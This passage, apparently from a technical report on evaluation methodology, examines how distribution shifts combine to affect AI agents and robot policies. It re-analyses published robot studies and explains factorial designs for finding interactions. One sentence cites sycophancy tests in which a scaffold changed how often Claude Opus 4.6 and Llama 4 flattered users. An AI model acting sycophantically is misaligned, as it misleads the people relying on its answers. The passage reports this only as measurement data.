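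A sample can miss rare failures even when conditions stay the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that deployment often involves orders of magnitude more requests than evaluation does. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. The paper proposes measuring how likely each test request is to produce the failure, then extrapolating from these probabilities to estimate the highest one among deployment requests. This method accounts for the larger number of requests, but it assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, so it does not answer Hubinger.

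### What a failed compound forecast refutes

Compound shifts also make failures harder to interpret. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from several assumptions together. If it fails, at least one of them is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

In the invented example, the forecaster predicts 47% for the cell in which everything is new, and the true rate is 25%. The forecast assumes that the new domain lowers the rate by about 10 points, the new tools by about 18, and the new wording by about 6, and that the combined drop is roughly the sum of the three. Someone who knows only the 22-point error cannot tell which assumption is wrong. The estimates of the separate drops are all correct to within 2 points, and the failure comes from adding them, so a developer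 who responded by studying how the agent handles new wording would waste the effort.

When a split changes one axis and is compared with a no-shift control, only one intended change could explain a difference in results. Changing three axes at once introduces three possible separate effects, three possible pairwise interactions and one possible three-way interaction.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose another invented forecaster expects the new domain and the new tools to lower the rate by 25 points each, and adds the two drops together. They correctly forecast 30% for the combined cell. But they would predict 55% for either change alone, when the true rates are 70% for the domain and 60% for the tools. They overestimate the harm of each change, and this offsets the extra harm of the combination, which they miss. A regulator who tested only the combined cell would wrongly conclude that this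 forecaster understood both changes.

Williams and colleagues made their deployment forecasts with a simulation that differed from real use in two ways. It used old conversations, and it ran the model in an imperfect copy of the product. They found that the resulting errors could point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

### Dividing the error among the axes

After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running the model in the simulator on conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between this run and the original forecast comes from the forecast's use of older conversations, and any difference between this run and real use comes from the simulator. Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

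This analysis updates the conversations before the environment. The order matters when effects are not additive. In the invented example, if an analyst introduces the new domain first, the error stays at 0 and then rises to 22 when the new tools are added, so the analyst attributes the whole increase to the tools. In the opposite order, the tools add 2 points and the domain adds 20.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result, deals with this by averaging each change's contribution over all possible orders. The table applies it to the 22-point error in the cell where everything is new. Each row shows one order and how many points of error each change adds in that order.

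| Order of the changes (invented example) | Domain | Tools | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain, tools, wording | 0 | +22 | 0 |
| Domain, wording, tools | 0 | +22 | 0 |
| Tools, domain, wording | +20 | +2 | 0 |
| Tools, wording, domain | +20 | +2 | 0 |
| Wording, domain, tools | +1 | +22 | −1 |
| Wording, tools, domain | +20 | +3 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +10.2 | +12.2 | −0.3 |

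The averages add up to 22, apart from rounding. They correctly attribute the error to the domain and the tools, not the wording, but they don't show that the domain and the tools cause a serious error only together. The averages would be almost the same for a forecaster who overestimated success by 10.2 points with a new domain alone and by 12.2 points with new tools alone, and whose errors simply added up. That forecaster needs to learn more about each change, while the one in the example needs to learn how the two changes interact. An estimate of the interaction would distinguish the two cases.

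The shares also depend on which quantity the analyst divides, as *The Statistical Compass* stresses for Shapley values in general. If the analyst used the size of each error and ignored its direction, the share for wording would change from −0.3 to +0.3.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, used Shapley values to explain why a model performs worse in a new environment. The same arithmetic works for forecast error, as in the table, but it requires a result for every combination of changes, and each added axis doubles the number of combinations. Zhang and colleagues avoid running them all by reweighting existing data. For example, to estimate the effect of changing only the patients' ages, they give more weight to patients in the old data whose ages are typical of the new environment.

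The researchers tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. The model's Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts, worsened by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this to age. When the researchers added older patients to the training data, the gap shrank by 36.6%. It is reassuring that the method detected age, because they had created part of the shift by removing older patients from the original training data. But nobody knows the correct percentage, so we can't tell from this test whether 29.5% is accurate.

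To use reweighting, the analyst needs data from both environments, must observe every variable, and must know which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues show why this causal knowledge is needed, using a simple model that predicts one quantity from another. The model's performance can fall by the same amount whichever quantity causes the other, but a different change is responsible in each case. They also assume that the underlying changes are independent, and that whatever occurs in the new environment occurred at least sometimes in the old one.

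A prediction evaluation will often violate the last assumption. If the agent never used the new tools in the initial evaluations, there are no records to reweight, and someone has to run the agent with those tools in the old domain to measure how much of the error the tools alone cause.

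## Whether combined shifts do more damage than single ones

In the invented example, a new domain lowers the agent's score by 10 points and new tools lower it by 20, but the two together lower it by 50. Researchers disagree about how often real systems behave like this. One study of robots concluded that most pairs of changes do no more harm than the worse change alone, while another found extra harm in every pair it tested. However, "extra" means more than an expected amount, and the two studies used different expected amounts.

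### Three expectations for a pair of shifts

Suppose an evaluator knows the success rate without any shift and the rate under each of two shifts alone. The evaluator can guess the rate under both shifts together in three common ways.

| Expectation | Expected rate with both shifts | New domain and new tools (invented example) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse shift | The lower of the two single-shift rates | 60% |
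| Multiplicative | First rate × second rate ÷ unshifted rate | 70 × 60 ÷ 80 = 52.5% |
| Additive | First rate + second rate − unshifted rate | 70 + 60 − 80 = 50% |

The true rate in the example is 30%, well below all three. The other two pairs match the additive expectation exactly and differ from the multiplicative one by only about a point.

The expectations correspond to different assumptions about which tasks each shift breaks. For example, an evaluator might run the same 100 tasks in every condition and find that the agent solves 80 of them without any shift. The new domain breaks 10 of the 80, and the new tools break 20. If the 10 are all among the 20, the agent still solves 60 tasks under both shifts, which matches the worse-shift expectation. If no task is in both groups, it solves 50. If the two shifts break tasks independently, on average 2.5 tasks are in both groups and the agent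 solves 52.5.

Overlap alone can't push the result below 50%. A true rate of 30% means that the agent solves at least 20 tasks under either change alone but fails them when both occur. This assumes that the agent always or never solves a given task under the same conditions, and that no shift makes a failed task succeed. A result below the additive expectation is therefore stronger evidence of an interaction between the shifts than a result that is only below one of the other expectations.

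When both shifts do harm, the worse-shift expectation is always the highest and the additive one the lowest. The multiplicative expectation exceeds the additive one by the product of the two losses divided by the unshifted rate. This gap is only 2.5 points in the example, but it would be about 32 points if the two shifts separately lowered a 95% rate by 50 and 60 points. The additive expectation would then be −15%, which is impossible.

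The choice of expectation can therefore decide the conclusion. If the combined rate in the example were 55% instead of 30%, one researcher could report that the shifts compound, because 55% is below the 60% for new tools alone. Another could report the opposite, because 55% is above the expected rates of both 52.5% and 50%.

### Pairs compared with the harder shift

Xie and colleagues tested whether two changes to a robot's surroundings do more damage together than the harder one does alone. In Factor World, their simulated benchmark, they tried all 21 pairs of seven changes, such as new lighting, table textures and camera positions. For 16 pairs, the success rate under both changes was within 6%, in relative terms, of the rate under the harder change alone. Two of the other five pairs were easier than the harder change alone. The researchers concluded that most pairs do not compound and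 that the changes can be studied individually.

A result inside this band can still fit the multiplicative expectation, which assumes that the easier shift lowers success by the same percentage whether it occurs alone or alongside the harder one. If new lighting alone lowers success by 4%, multiplication predicts that adding it to a new table texture will lower success by another 4%, a drop small enough to count as no compounding. Many of the shifts may have been this mild. When the researchers trained the robot in 100 varied environments, no single change lowered its success by as much as 10 points, although some had lowered it by up to 40 points after training in only five.

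They also tested two pairs of shifts on the real robot. Its success rate had been 91.7% without a shift, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 80.6% with new distracting objects and only 52.8% with new table textures.

| Pair (real robot) | Worse shift (%) | Multiplicative (%) | Additive (%) | Observed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table texture and distractors | 52.8 | 46.4 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| Table texture and background | 52.8 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 55.6 |

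Xie and colleagues describe both pairs as no harder than the new table textures alone. The observed rates are closest to those expected if only the worse shift in each pair mattered, but there were too few trials to establish this.

The team ran 12 trials for each setting, two in each of six tasks. It used three table textures, three sets of distractors and three backgrounds, so each of these changes had 36 trials. The published rates for the two pairs are also consistent with 36 trials each. Adding 24 trials each for lighting and camera position and 12 without a shift gives 240 trials per version of the robot's training. The study compared six versions, which matches its reported total of 1,440 trials.

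For texture and distractors, the worse-shift expectation is therefore 19 successes in 36 trials, the multiplicative expectation is about 17, and the additive expectation is 15. The robot succeeded 18 times. A 50% success rate from 36 trials has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way, and all three expectations fall well within it. The comparison with table texture alone is even less certain, because that rate also comes from 36 trials. The true success rate for the pair could be anywhere from about 26 points lower to 20 points higher than the rate for texture alone.

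Detecting the 11-point difference between the worse-shift and additive expectations with 80% probability would take about 310 trials in each of the two conditions. For texture and background, the two expectations differ by 2.8 points, or one success in 36 trials. The real-robot results are compatible with the claim that these shifts don't compound, but they are a very weak test of it.

### Pairs compared with multiplied success rates

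Fei and colleagues had far more data, with 2,000 trials per condition. They tested OpenVLA-OFT under six shifts, alone and in all 15 pairs. They left out reworded instructions because the model made so little use of language. Their measure, the "compositionality gap", is the covariance between the presence of one shift and the presence of the other among successful trials.

This sounds quite different from the three expectations, but its sign tests one of them. Write s00 for the success rate without a shift, s10 and s01 for the rates with one shift, s11 for the rate with both, and S for the sum of all four. The share of successes that occurred under both shifts is s11/S. The shares that occurred under the first shift and under the second are (s10 + s11)/S and (s01 + s11)/S. The gap is the first share minus the product of the other two:

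gap = s11/S − (s10 + s11)(s01 + s11)/S²

Putting everything over S² and cancelling terms gives:

gap = (s11 × s00 − s10 × s01)/S²

Since S² is positive, the gap is negative exactly when s11 is less than the multiplicative expectation, s10 × s01 ÷ s00. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. In the invented example, the gap for domain and tools is only −0.03, although the true rate is 22.5 points below the multiplicative expectation.

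The gap was negative for all 15 pairs. The table shows the three expectations, recalculated from the published success rates. "Layout" means added or moved objects, "robot" means a new starting position for the arm, and "noise" means blurred or otherwise degraded images.

| Pair | Worse shift (%) | Multiplicative (%) | Additive (%) | Observed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout and background | 71.8 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 57.0 |
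| Layout and light | 71.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 57.2 |
| Layout and camera | 57.3 | 42.3 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Layout and robot | 39.1 | 28.9 | 13.8 | 24.4 |
| Layout and noise | 71.5 | 52.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Background and light | 82.1 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 67.1 |
| Background and camera | 57.3 | 50.6 | 46.0 | 37.7 |
| Background and robot | 39.1 | 34.5 | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Background and noise | 71.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 51.1 |
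| Light and camera | 57.3 | 48.4 | 42.3 | 39.7 |
| Light and robot | 39.1 | 33.1 | 24.1 | 29.7 |
| Light and noise | 71.5 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 54.0 |
| Camera and robot | 39.1 | 23.1 | −0.7 | 19.1 |
| Camera and noise | 57.3 | 42.2 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Robot and noise | 39.1 | 28.8 | 13.5 | 22.2 |

Every observed rate is below both the worse-shift and the multiplicative expectations. Seven pairs are below the additive expectation and eight are above it, including all five with a new starting position for the arm. That shift alone lowers the rate by 58 points, so a second shift can't lower it much further.

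These figures use an unshifted rate of 97.1% from the study's main experiment, because the table of pairs doesn't include one. The two experiments differ somewhat. For new backgrounds, the success rate is 92.4% in the main experiment and 85.75% in the pair experiment. Even if the unshifted rate were 100%, all 15 pairs would still fall short of the multiplicative expectation, but three of the seven pairs below the additive expectation would move above it.

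Fei and colleagues tested each shortfall with a chi-squared test and found 12 of the 15 significant at the 5% level. Only five would remain significant after a strict correction for running 15 tests. But their test uses only the numbers of successes, which makes it less sensitive than one that also uses the failures. If the unshifted rate also rests on 2,000 independent trials, including the failures makes all 15 shortfalls significant before any correction. The shortfall relative to multiplication is therefore probably real for this model.

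### Whether the combined results are unpredictable

Fei and colleagues conclude from the negative gaps that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable". This claim is much stronger than saying that success rates don't multiply. It suggests that results for single shifts are a poor basis for predicting results for pairs.

Their own data cast doubt on this. On average, the multiplicative expectation misses the observed rate by 6.6 points, the additive one by 5.8 and the worse-shift one by 17.2. The multiplicative expectation is always too high, and multiplying it by 0.85 for every pair reduces the average miss to 2.2 points and the largest to 5.6. The shifts do interact, but for this model most of the interaction follows a simple pattern that a forecaster could learn.

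The factor of 0.85 comes from the same 15 results that it fits, so the fit isn't a successful forecast. If the same factor also predicted results for new pairs or another model, that would be a successful forecast. Fei and colleagues report pairs for only one model, which is also too little evidence to show that anything is intrinsic to generalisation.

A few pairs deviate from the pattern. When background and camera shift together, success is only 75% of the multiplicative expectation, compared with 94% for layout and light. Success is also 8 points below the additive expectation for background and camera, and 9 points below it for background and noise. These two shortfalls are too large to be due to chance, and overlap between the tasks that each shift breaks can't explain them either, so some tasks that usually succeed under each shift alone must fail when both occur.

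Combined shifts may do more damage because one shift can remove a backup that a model needs to cope with another. OpenVLA-OFT uses images from two cameras, one watching the scene and one on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues replaced the scene camera's images with black frames, and three models that had coped well with new lighting still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. When they blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero. If the scene camera moves, the robot may therefore depend on its wrist camera, and a new table texture could then do more harm than usual. The team didn't test this explanation. An AI agent might have a similar weakness if it relies on familiar tools to check its work in an unfamiliar domain.

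### Many changes at once

Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, tested robot control models on 20 simulated tasks with 14 possible changes, including new colours, object sizes, lighting and camera positions. They report that the success rate fell by 30% to 50% of its original value across the individual changes, and by more than 75% of that value when they combined changes.

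The 75% figure comes from simultaneously applying every change that a task allowed, rather than just two. Every task allowed at least seven, though some changes were impossible for some tasks, such as altering the texture of an object that the simulator can't retexture. If seven changes each removed 30% of the remaining successes, the success rate would fall by 92%. Taken literally, the headline figures therefore suggest less damage than multiplication would predict, although they sound like strong evidence of compounding.

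Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. PerAct, one of the two stronger models trained for these tasks, completed at least 60% of attempts on six of them when nothing was changed. On two of those six, single changes did so much damage that even the multiplicative expectation was almost zero. The table shows the other four.

| Task (PerAct) | No change (%) | Worst single change (%) | Multiplicative (%) | All changes (%) |
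| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a basketball in a hoop | 100 | 48 | 14 | 0 |
| Close a laptop lid | 96 | 80 | 58 | 80 |
| Get ice from a fridge | 60 | 40 | Over 100 | 4 |
| Put meat on a grill | 92 | 60 | 17 | 44 |

The laptop result equals the worse-shift expectation, and the grill result is between the worse-shift and multiplicative expectations. The ice task is the closest real counterpart to the invented example. Only two of its 11 changes lowered the success rate when applied alone, but combining them all lowered it from 60% to 4%. Several single changes seemed to help, probably because the unshifted rate of 60% was low by chance, and this is why the multiplicative expectation is above 100%.

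Each rate comes from only 25 attempts and one training run, so most of the differences in the table are uncertain by 20 points or more. The ice result is still hard to attribute to chance. An evaluator who tested all 11 changes one at a time would have expected the robot to get ice in most attempts, but it succeeded only once in 25.

Some of the damage may come from harder tasks rather than a failure to generalise. When Pumacay and colleagues trained PerAct with all the changes present, its average success rate under those changes rose by 21.1 points, about three-quarters of the 28.1 points it had lost. The remaining loss suggests that the combined changes make the tasks harder even for a model that has seen them in training.

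In a small test, a real robot had to slide a block. When the researchers added distracting objects and changed the block's size, the robot succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts. When they also changed the lighting and the table texture, it surprisingly succeeded in 18 of 50. The difference could be due to chance, but the two additional changes did no visible harm.

### Changes to the training data

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, varied the data on which they trained image classifiers and kept the test distribution fixed. A prediction evaluation instead keeps the model fixed and varies the test conditions. The study covers 26 methods, more than 100,000 models and 168 pairs of training and test data.

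One of their datasets contains simple shapes, and the classifier has to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart. In the test images, every combination of shape, colour, background and size is equally common. The researchers then built three kinds of flawed training data:

- In a *spurious correlation*, an irrelevant feature almost always gives away the answer. For example, nearly all squares are red and nearly all hearts are blue.
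- In *low data drift*, some feature values are rare, so the classifier sees few red objects of any shape.
- In an *unseen data shift*, some values are missing completely, for example when no training image contains a blue object.

The researchers combined flaws by applying each one to a different feature. For example, a dataset could have a correlation between shape and object colour as well as a missing background colour. Each of five datasets had nine single-flaw versions and 24 combined ones. The other three of the 168 pairs came from real-world datasets whose flaws the researchers did not control.

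Jeon and colleagues found that combinations were harder than single flaws on average. However, adding other flaws to a spurious correlation made almost no further difference, which roughly matches the worse-shift expectation. A spurious correlation alone was also harder than the other two flaws together. Combining those two flaws was worse than either alone, so their joint effect exceeded the worse-shift expectation. The researchers didn't compare their results with the additive or multiplicative expectations.

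A spurious correlation may dominate because it can reduce accuracy to chance by itself. A classifier that has learned to treat red as "square" ignores shape, whether or not the background is familiar. Its accuracy on the balanced test images would be about one in three, the same as guessing, so a second flaw could hardly lower it. The small additional loss would not show that the classifier could handle the second flaw, which might begin to matter if someone removed the correlation from the training data.

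The comparison between kinds of flaws also rests on fairly little data. To be fair, it needs training sets of equal size, which the researchers could arrange mainly for the shapes and for one dataset of celebrity faces. These sets were small, with about 1,100 images of shapes and 230 of faces.

The three real-world datasets that Jeon and colleagues used come from the WILDS benchmark. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), who created it, had already found that shifts compound in some datasets but not in others. In a set of satellite images, accuracy differed between world regions only when the images also came from later years than the training data. In a set of Amazon reviews, accuracy for the reviewers on whom the model did worst was similar whether or not the training data included those reviewers.

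### How much of the disagreement comes from the yardstick

The two robot studies that tested pairs of shifts seem to contradict each other, but they used different expectations. Xie and colleagues compared each pair with the harder of its two shifts, and 16 of the 21 Factor World pairs came within 6% of it. By the same measure, the 15 pairs tested by Fei and colleagues were 18% to 51% below the harder shift, so the studies would still disagree if both had used this expectation.

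The severity of the shifts probably explains part of the difference. The mildest of the six shifts that Fei and colleagues combined, a new background, lowered success by about 12% on its own, so every pair would have fallen outside the 6% band even if success rates had multiplied perfectly. In Factor World, many pairs may have included a change that did almost no harm alone.

Training may explain more of the difference. The Factor World robots learned in environments that varied in all seven respects at once, so they had practised with combinations, although not the exact ones in the test. OpenVLA-OFT had learned from standard demonstrations without deliberate variation. Fei and colleagues also trained a version on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised success with moved cameras from 55.6% to 92.8%. They didn't publish that version's results for pairs of shifts, which would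 show whether varied training also reduces the extra damage from combining them.

How strongly each study states its conclusion depends more on how the effects of single shifts are expected to combine. In Fei and colleagues' study, success rates under pairs of shifts are consistently lower than expected if success rates should multiply, but not if losses should add. The COLOSSEUM reports a fall of more than 75% under combined shifts, which is dramatic compared with the 30% to 50% fall from one change but unremarkable compared with the effect of compounding seven or more such falls. Readers can make these comparisons only if a study publishes the unshifted rate, the rate for each single shift and the combined rate, all from the same experiment.

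None of these studies tested language-model agents, so a forecaster can't use them to choose between the expectations for an agent with new tools in a new domain. Their results still make the worse-shift expectation a risky default. It was far too optimistic for all 15 of OpenVLA-OFT's pairs and for PerAct's attempts to get ice from the fridge, and the real-robot results that seem to support it come from only 36 trials per pair.

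## Factorial designs that test axes alone and together

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume how shifts combine can use a *full two-level factorial design*. Each axis has one old and one new setting, and the evaluator runs the model in every combination of settings, or cell. With k axes there are 2^k cells, so the invented example needs eight.

The forecaster submits a forecast for every cell before seeing any results. If the evaluator revealed some results early, the forecaster could use them as additional initial evaluations, which would make the remaining forecasts easier. The unshifted cell also needs a forecast, because its new tasks serve as the no-shift control.

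A prediction evaluation should analyse the forecast error, because the evaluator wants to learn about the forecaster. Most factorial experiments instead analyse the outcome, which here would be the agent's success rate. Changing one axis can lower that rate sharply and still be easy to predict. New tools alone lower the invented agent's success rate by 20 points, but the forecast for that cell is only 2 points too high. An axis that has no effect on the agent can also produce a large forecast error if the forecaster expected a drop.

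Using forecast errors also avoids much of the dispute about which measure to use, because the evaluator compares each forecast with the result, whatever the forecaster assumes about how losses combine.

### Calculating the effects

The main effect of an axis on the forecast error is a difference between two averages:

main effect of A = average error with A new − average error with A old

In the invented example, the errors in the four cells with a new domain are 0, 22, 0 and 22, which average 11. The errors in the four cells with the old domain are 0, 2, −1 and 2, which average 0.75. The main effect of the domain is therefore 10.25 points.

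An interaction measures how much the effect of one axis depends on another:

AB interaction = ½ × (effect of A with B new − effect of A with B old)

Moving to a new domain raises the error by 20 points on average with new tools, but by only 0.5 with old tools. The interaction is half the difference, or 9.75 points. Some writers don't halve the difference and would report 19.5, so a reader has to check which convention a study uses.

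One formula covers all seven effects. Write +1 for a new setting and −1 for an old one. For each cell, multiply together the signs of the axes that the effect names, and then calculate:

effect = (sum over all cells of sign × error) ÷ 2^(k−1)

An evaluator can apply this formula to the forecasts and the true success rates as well as the errors. Each effect on the error equals the effect on the forecast minus the effect on the true rate.

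| Effect (invented example) | In the forecasts | In the true rates | In the forecast errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain (A) | −9.75 | −20 | +10.25 |
| Tools (B) | −17.75 | −30 | +12.25 |
| Wording (C) | −5.25 | −5 | −0.25 |
| Domain and tools (AB) | −0.25 | −10 | +9.75 |
| Domain and wording (AC) | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Tools and wording (BC) | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| All three (ABC) | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

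New wording lowers the agent's success rate by 5 points, and the forecaster expected 5.25, so the forecast error is close to zero. The real mistake is in the AB row, where the forecaster expected almost no interaction between domain and tools, but the true rates show a large one. If the forecaster had expected it, the agent would have failed just as often, but the last column would show no AB interaction.

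The choice of scale still matters a little because the errors are in percentage points. A forecaster whose forecasts were always 10% too high in relative terms would be 8 points too high in the unshifted cell and 2.5 points too high in the hardest one. The analysis would show a main effect of −3 for tools, even though the forecaster made the same relative error in every cell.

### When main effects mislead

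A new domain adds 20 points to the forecast error when the tools are new, and 0 or 1 when they are old. The main effect of 10.25 is the average of these increases, but no case in the example has an increase near 10 points. If the developer subtracted 10 points from every new-domain forecast to correct for the main effect, two correct forecasts would become 10 points too low, and the two bad ones would still be 12 points too high.

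Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in a main effect. If a forecaster had predicted that the scaffold in Gringras's sycophancy tests would make no difference, the forecast would have been 16.8 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18.8 points too low for Llama 4. The scaffold's main effect on the error, averaged over the two models, would have been only −1 point, while its interaction with the choice of model would have been 17.8 points in size.

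An evaluator should therefore check the interactions before interpreting any main effect. If an interaction is about as large as the main effects involved, it is clearer to report the effect of each axis at each setting of the other.

### Precision for the same number of runs

For the same total number of runs, the factorial design usually measures each main effect more precisely than changing one axis at a time, because every run contributes to every effect. This holds even though the factorial design spreads those runs across eight cells instead of four.

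Suppose the evaluator can afford N runs and each result has variance σ². The forecasts are fixed numbers, so only the observed results vary by chance. One-at-a-time testing of k axes needs k + 1 conditions, including the unshifted one, with N/(k + 1) runs each. An effect is the difference between two conditions:

variance (one at a time) = 2σ²(k + 1)/N

In the factorial design, each axis is new in half of the runs and old in the other half, so an effect compares two averages of N/2 runs:

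variance (factorial) = 2σ² ÷ (N/2) = 4σ²/N

To match the precision of the factorial design, a one-at-a-time plan for k axes needs (k + 1)/2 times as many runs, which is twice as many with three axes and four times as many with seven. Giving the shared unshifted condition a larger share of the runs reduces the ratio for three axes from 2 to about 1.9.

In the invented example, 800 runs would allow 100 per cell in the factorial design. Each effect would then have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to detect the three large effects. One-at-a-time testing with 200 runs per condition would give margins of 8 to 9 points and could not estimate any interaction.

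A factorial design can need far fewer participants than separate trials. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes IMPROVE-2, a trial of seven components of a treatment for depression. The researchers calculated that they needed 632 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of any component. Seven separate trials of that size would have needed 4,424.

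The formula needs qualifying for AI evaluations because it assumes that the one-at-a-time plan includes a new unshifted condition. If very precise initial results could replace that condition in both designs, the two would be about equally precise with three axes, and the factorial design would be more precise only with four or more. But neither design would then have a no-shift control, and the ImageNet replication showed how risky that is.

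The formula also assumes that every run uses a separate task. An evaluator would more likely write 100 tasks for each domain and run each one with both sets of tools and both wordings. This makes the comparisons of tools and wording more precise, since the same tasks are run under both conditions. The comparison of domains becomes less precise, because it uses 100 tasks per domain instead of 400.

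The gain in precision applies only to effects averaged over the other axes. Just two cells of the factorial design would be relevant to the effect of a new domain with old tools and old wording, giving a margin of about 12 points. The one-at-a-time plan would estimate the same effect with a margin of about 8 points.

### Fisher's argument against one question at a time

Agricultural researchers had a similar debate a century ago. Sir John Russell, the director of Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, advised experimenters in a 1926 article to ask only one question at a time. Ronald Fisher, the station's statistician, argued in the same journal that this popular advice was completely mistaken (*The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher 1926). If an experimenter asks nature a single question, he wrote, "she will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed."

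The metaphor describes an interaction. A fertiliser may help some varieties of a crop and not others. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, Fisher and a colleague had already published an analysis of such a case in 1923. It examined how potato varieties responded to manure, with separate terms for the main effects and the interaction.

Speed adds that in 1926 Fisher could not have named one experiment successfully designed and analysed on his principles. Later experiments supported his principles better. Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF, for example, wanted to know whether a cheaper cage would shorten the life of a bearing, and planned four runs with each type of cage. The statistician Christer Hellstrand showed them that they could vary two more factors in the same eight runs. The cage made little difference, but the other two factors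 had a surprising effect. The table shows the relative life of the bearings, averaged over the two cages. Osculation is how closely the ring's groove fits the ball.

| | Standard osculation | Modified osculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard heat treatment | 18 | 23 |
| Modified heat treatment | 21 | 106 |

An engineer who tested the two modifications separately would have seen gains of 5 and 3 and expected the combination to give a life of about 26. The company had made similar bearings for decades without discovering the effect. The two changes here help each other, whereas those in the invented example make each other worse. One-at-a-time testing misses both interactions because it never tries the changes together.

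Speed also reports the criticism that Fisher concentrated on the random error within one experiment, which is often far smaller than the variation between years or locations. This seems relevant to AI evaluations because the margin of error in a factorial design covers only the new domain that the evaluator chose, not new domains in general.

### The case for adaptive one-at-a-time testing

One-at-a-time testing still has defenders among engineers. In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer studied an adaptive version for improving a product. The engineer changes one factor, keeps the change if the product gets better or undoes it if the product gets worse, and then makes the next change to the best version so far. In Frey's description in *Robust Design*, the procedure stops after the engineer has changed every factor once.

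The researchers simulated this procedure using 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments and compared it with orthogonal arrays, which are balanced designs that usually test only some of the combinations. Under some conditions, the adaptive procedure led to better products on average, although it is statistically less efficient and gives less information about why the product improved.

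*Sequential optimization through adaptive design of experiments*, by Frey's doctoral student Wang, analyses the procedure mathematically. Frey and Wang also proved that it achieves a large share of the possible improvement as long as random error is not large compared with the main effects. It beats the smallest fractional designs when interactions are not small compared with the main effects. This is plausible because the engineer makes each change to the best version so far, and so sees how it works with the changes already kept.

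This result doesn't contradict Fisher, because finding a good combination is a different goal from measuring effects. Someone applying the procedure to the invented agent would try the new domain, the new tools and the new wording in turn, and undo each change because success fell. They would end at the unshifted cell, which is the best of the eight, without ever testing the new domain and the new tools together, where the forecast fails.

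An evaluator could instead use the procedure to search for the largest forecast error, keeping a change only if the error grows. In the invented example, this works if the evaluator changes the tools before the domain. The new tools raise the error to 2 points, so the evaluator keeps them, and the new domain then raises it to 22. If the evaluator changes the domain first, the error does not grow, so the evaluator undoes that change and the search ends with an error of only 2 points. An evaluator with no reason to prefer either order has an even chance of missing the failure, and random error could mislead the search further. The search could still help find conditions where forecasts are poor with little testing, provided that the forecaster had already submitted forecasts for all eight cells.

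### Running only some of the cells

A *fractional factorial design* saves money by leaving out some cells according to a fixed pattern. The drawback is aliasing, where two effects produce the same contrast in the remaining cells, so researchers can't tell them apart.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example runs only the cells A, B, C and ABC. This is a natural choice, since it tests each change alone and then everything together. The forecast errors are 0, 2, −1 and 22. To estimate the main effect of wording, the evaluator compares the two cells with new wording to the two with old wording:

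estimated effect of wording = (−1 + 22)/2 − (0 + 2)/2 = 9.5

The full design gave an effect of −0.25 points for wording. The 9.5 points estimated from these four cells come almost entirely from the interaction between domain and tools. In these cells, the wording is new when the domain and tools are both old (C) or both new (ABC), and old otherwise. The contrast for wording is therefore identical to the contrast for the AB interaction, and the estimate is the sum of the two effects, −0.25 + 9.75.

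The other half of the design consists of the unshifted cell, AB, AC and BC. From these cells, the evaluator would estimate the effect of wording as −10, which is the main effect minus the interaction. The same forecaster would therefore look far too optimistic about new wording in the first half and far too pessimistic in the second.

| Estimated effect on the error (invented example) | Cells A, B, C, ABC | Cells none, AB, AC, BC | All eight cells |
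| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | +10.5 | +10 | +10.25 |
| Tools | +12.5 | +12 | +12.25 |
| Wording | +9.5 | −10 | −0.25 |

An evaluator looking at the individual cells of the first half would probably become suspicious, because the forecast for new wording alone was only 1 point off. The three separate errors add up to +1, but the combined error is 22. If the forecast for the unshifted cell is known to be right, the remaining 21 points must come from interactions. The evaluator can't tell from these results which pair of axes is responsible, but running just one more cell, AB, would be enough to point to the domain and the tools.

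With more axes, the designer can choose which effects to alias with each other. A design's *resolution* describes how they are aliased. At resolution III, main effects are separate from each other but mixed with two-way interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are also separate from two-way interactions, but some of these interactions are mixed with each other. At resolution V, all main effects and two-way interactions are separate from each other, though still mixed with interactions among three or more axes. The table gives the smallest standard designs, which use either all the cells or a fraction of them, such as a half or a quarter.

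| Axes | Conditions when changing one at a time | Cells at resolution III | Cells that separate all two-way interactions | All cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 128 |
| 10 | 11 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |

Testing Chan's ten features with two settings each would therefore take 128 cells instead of 1,024, if the evaluator assumes that interactions among three or more features are negligible.

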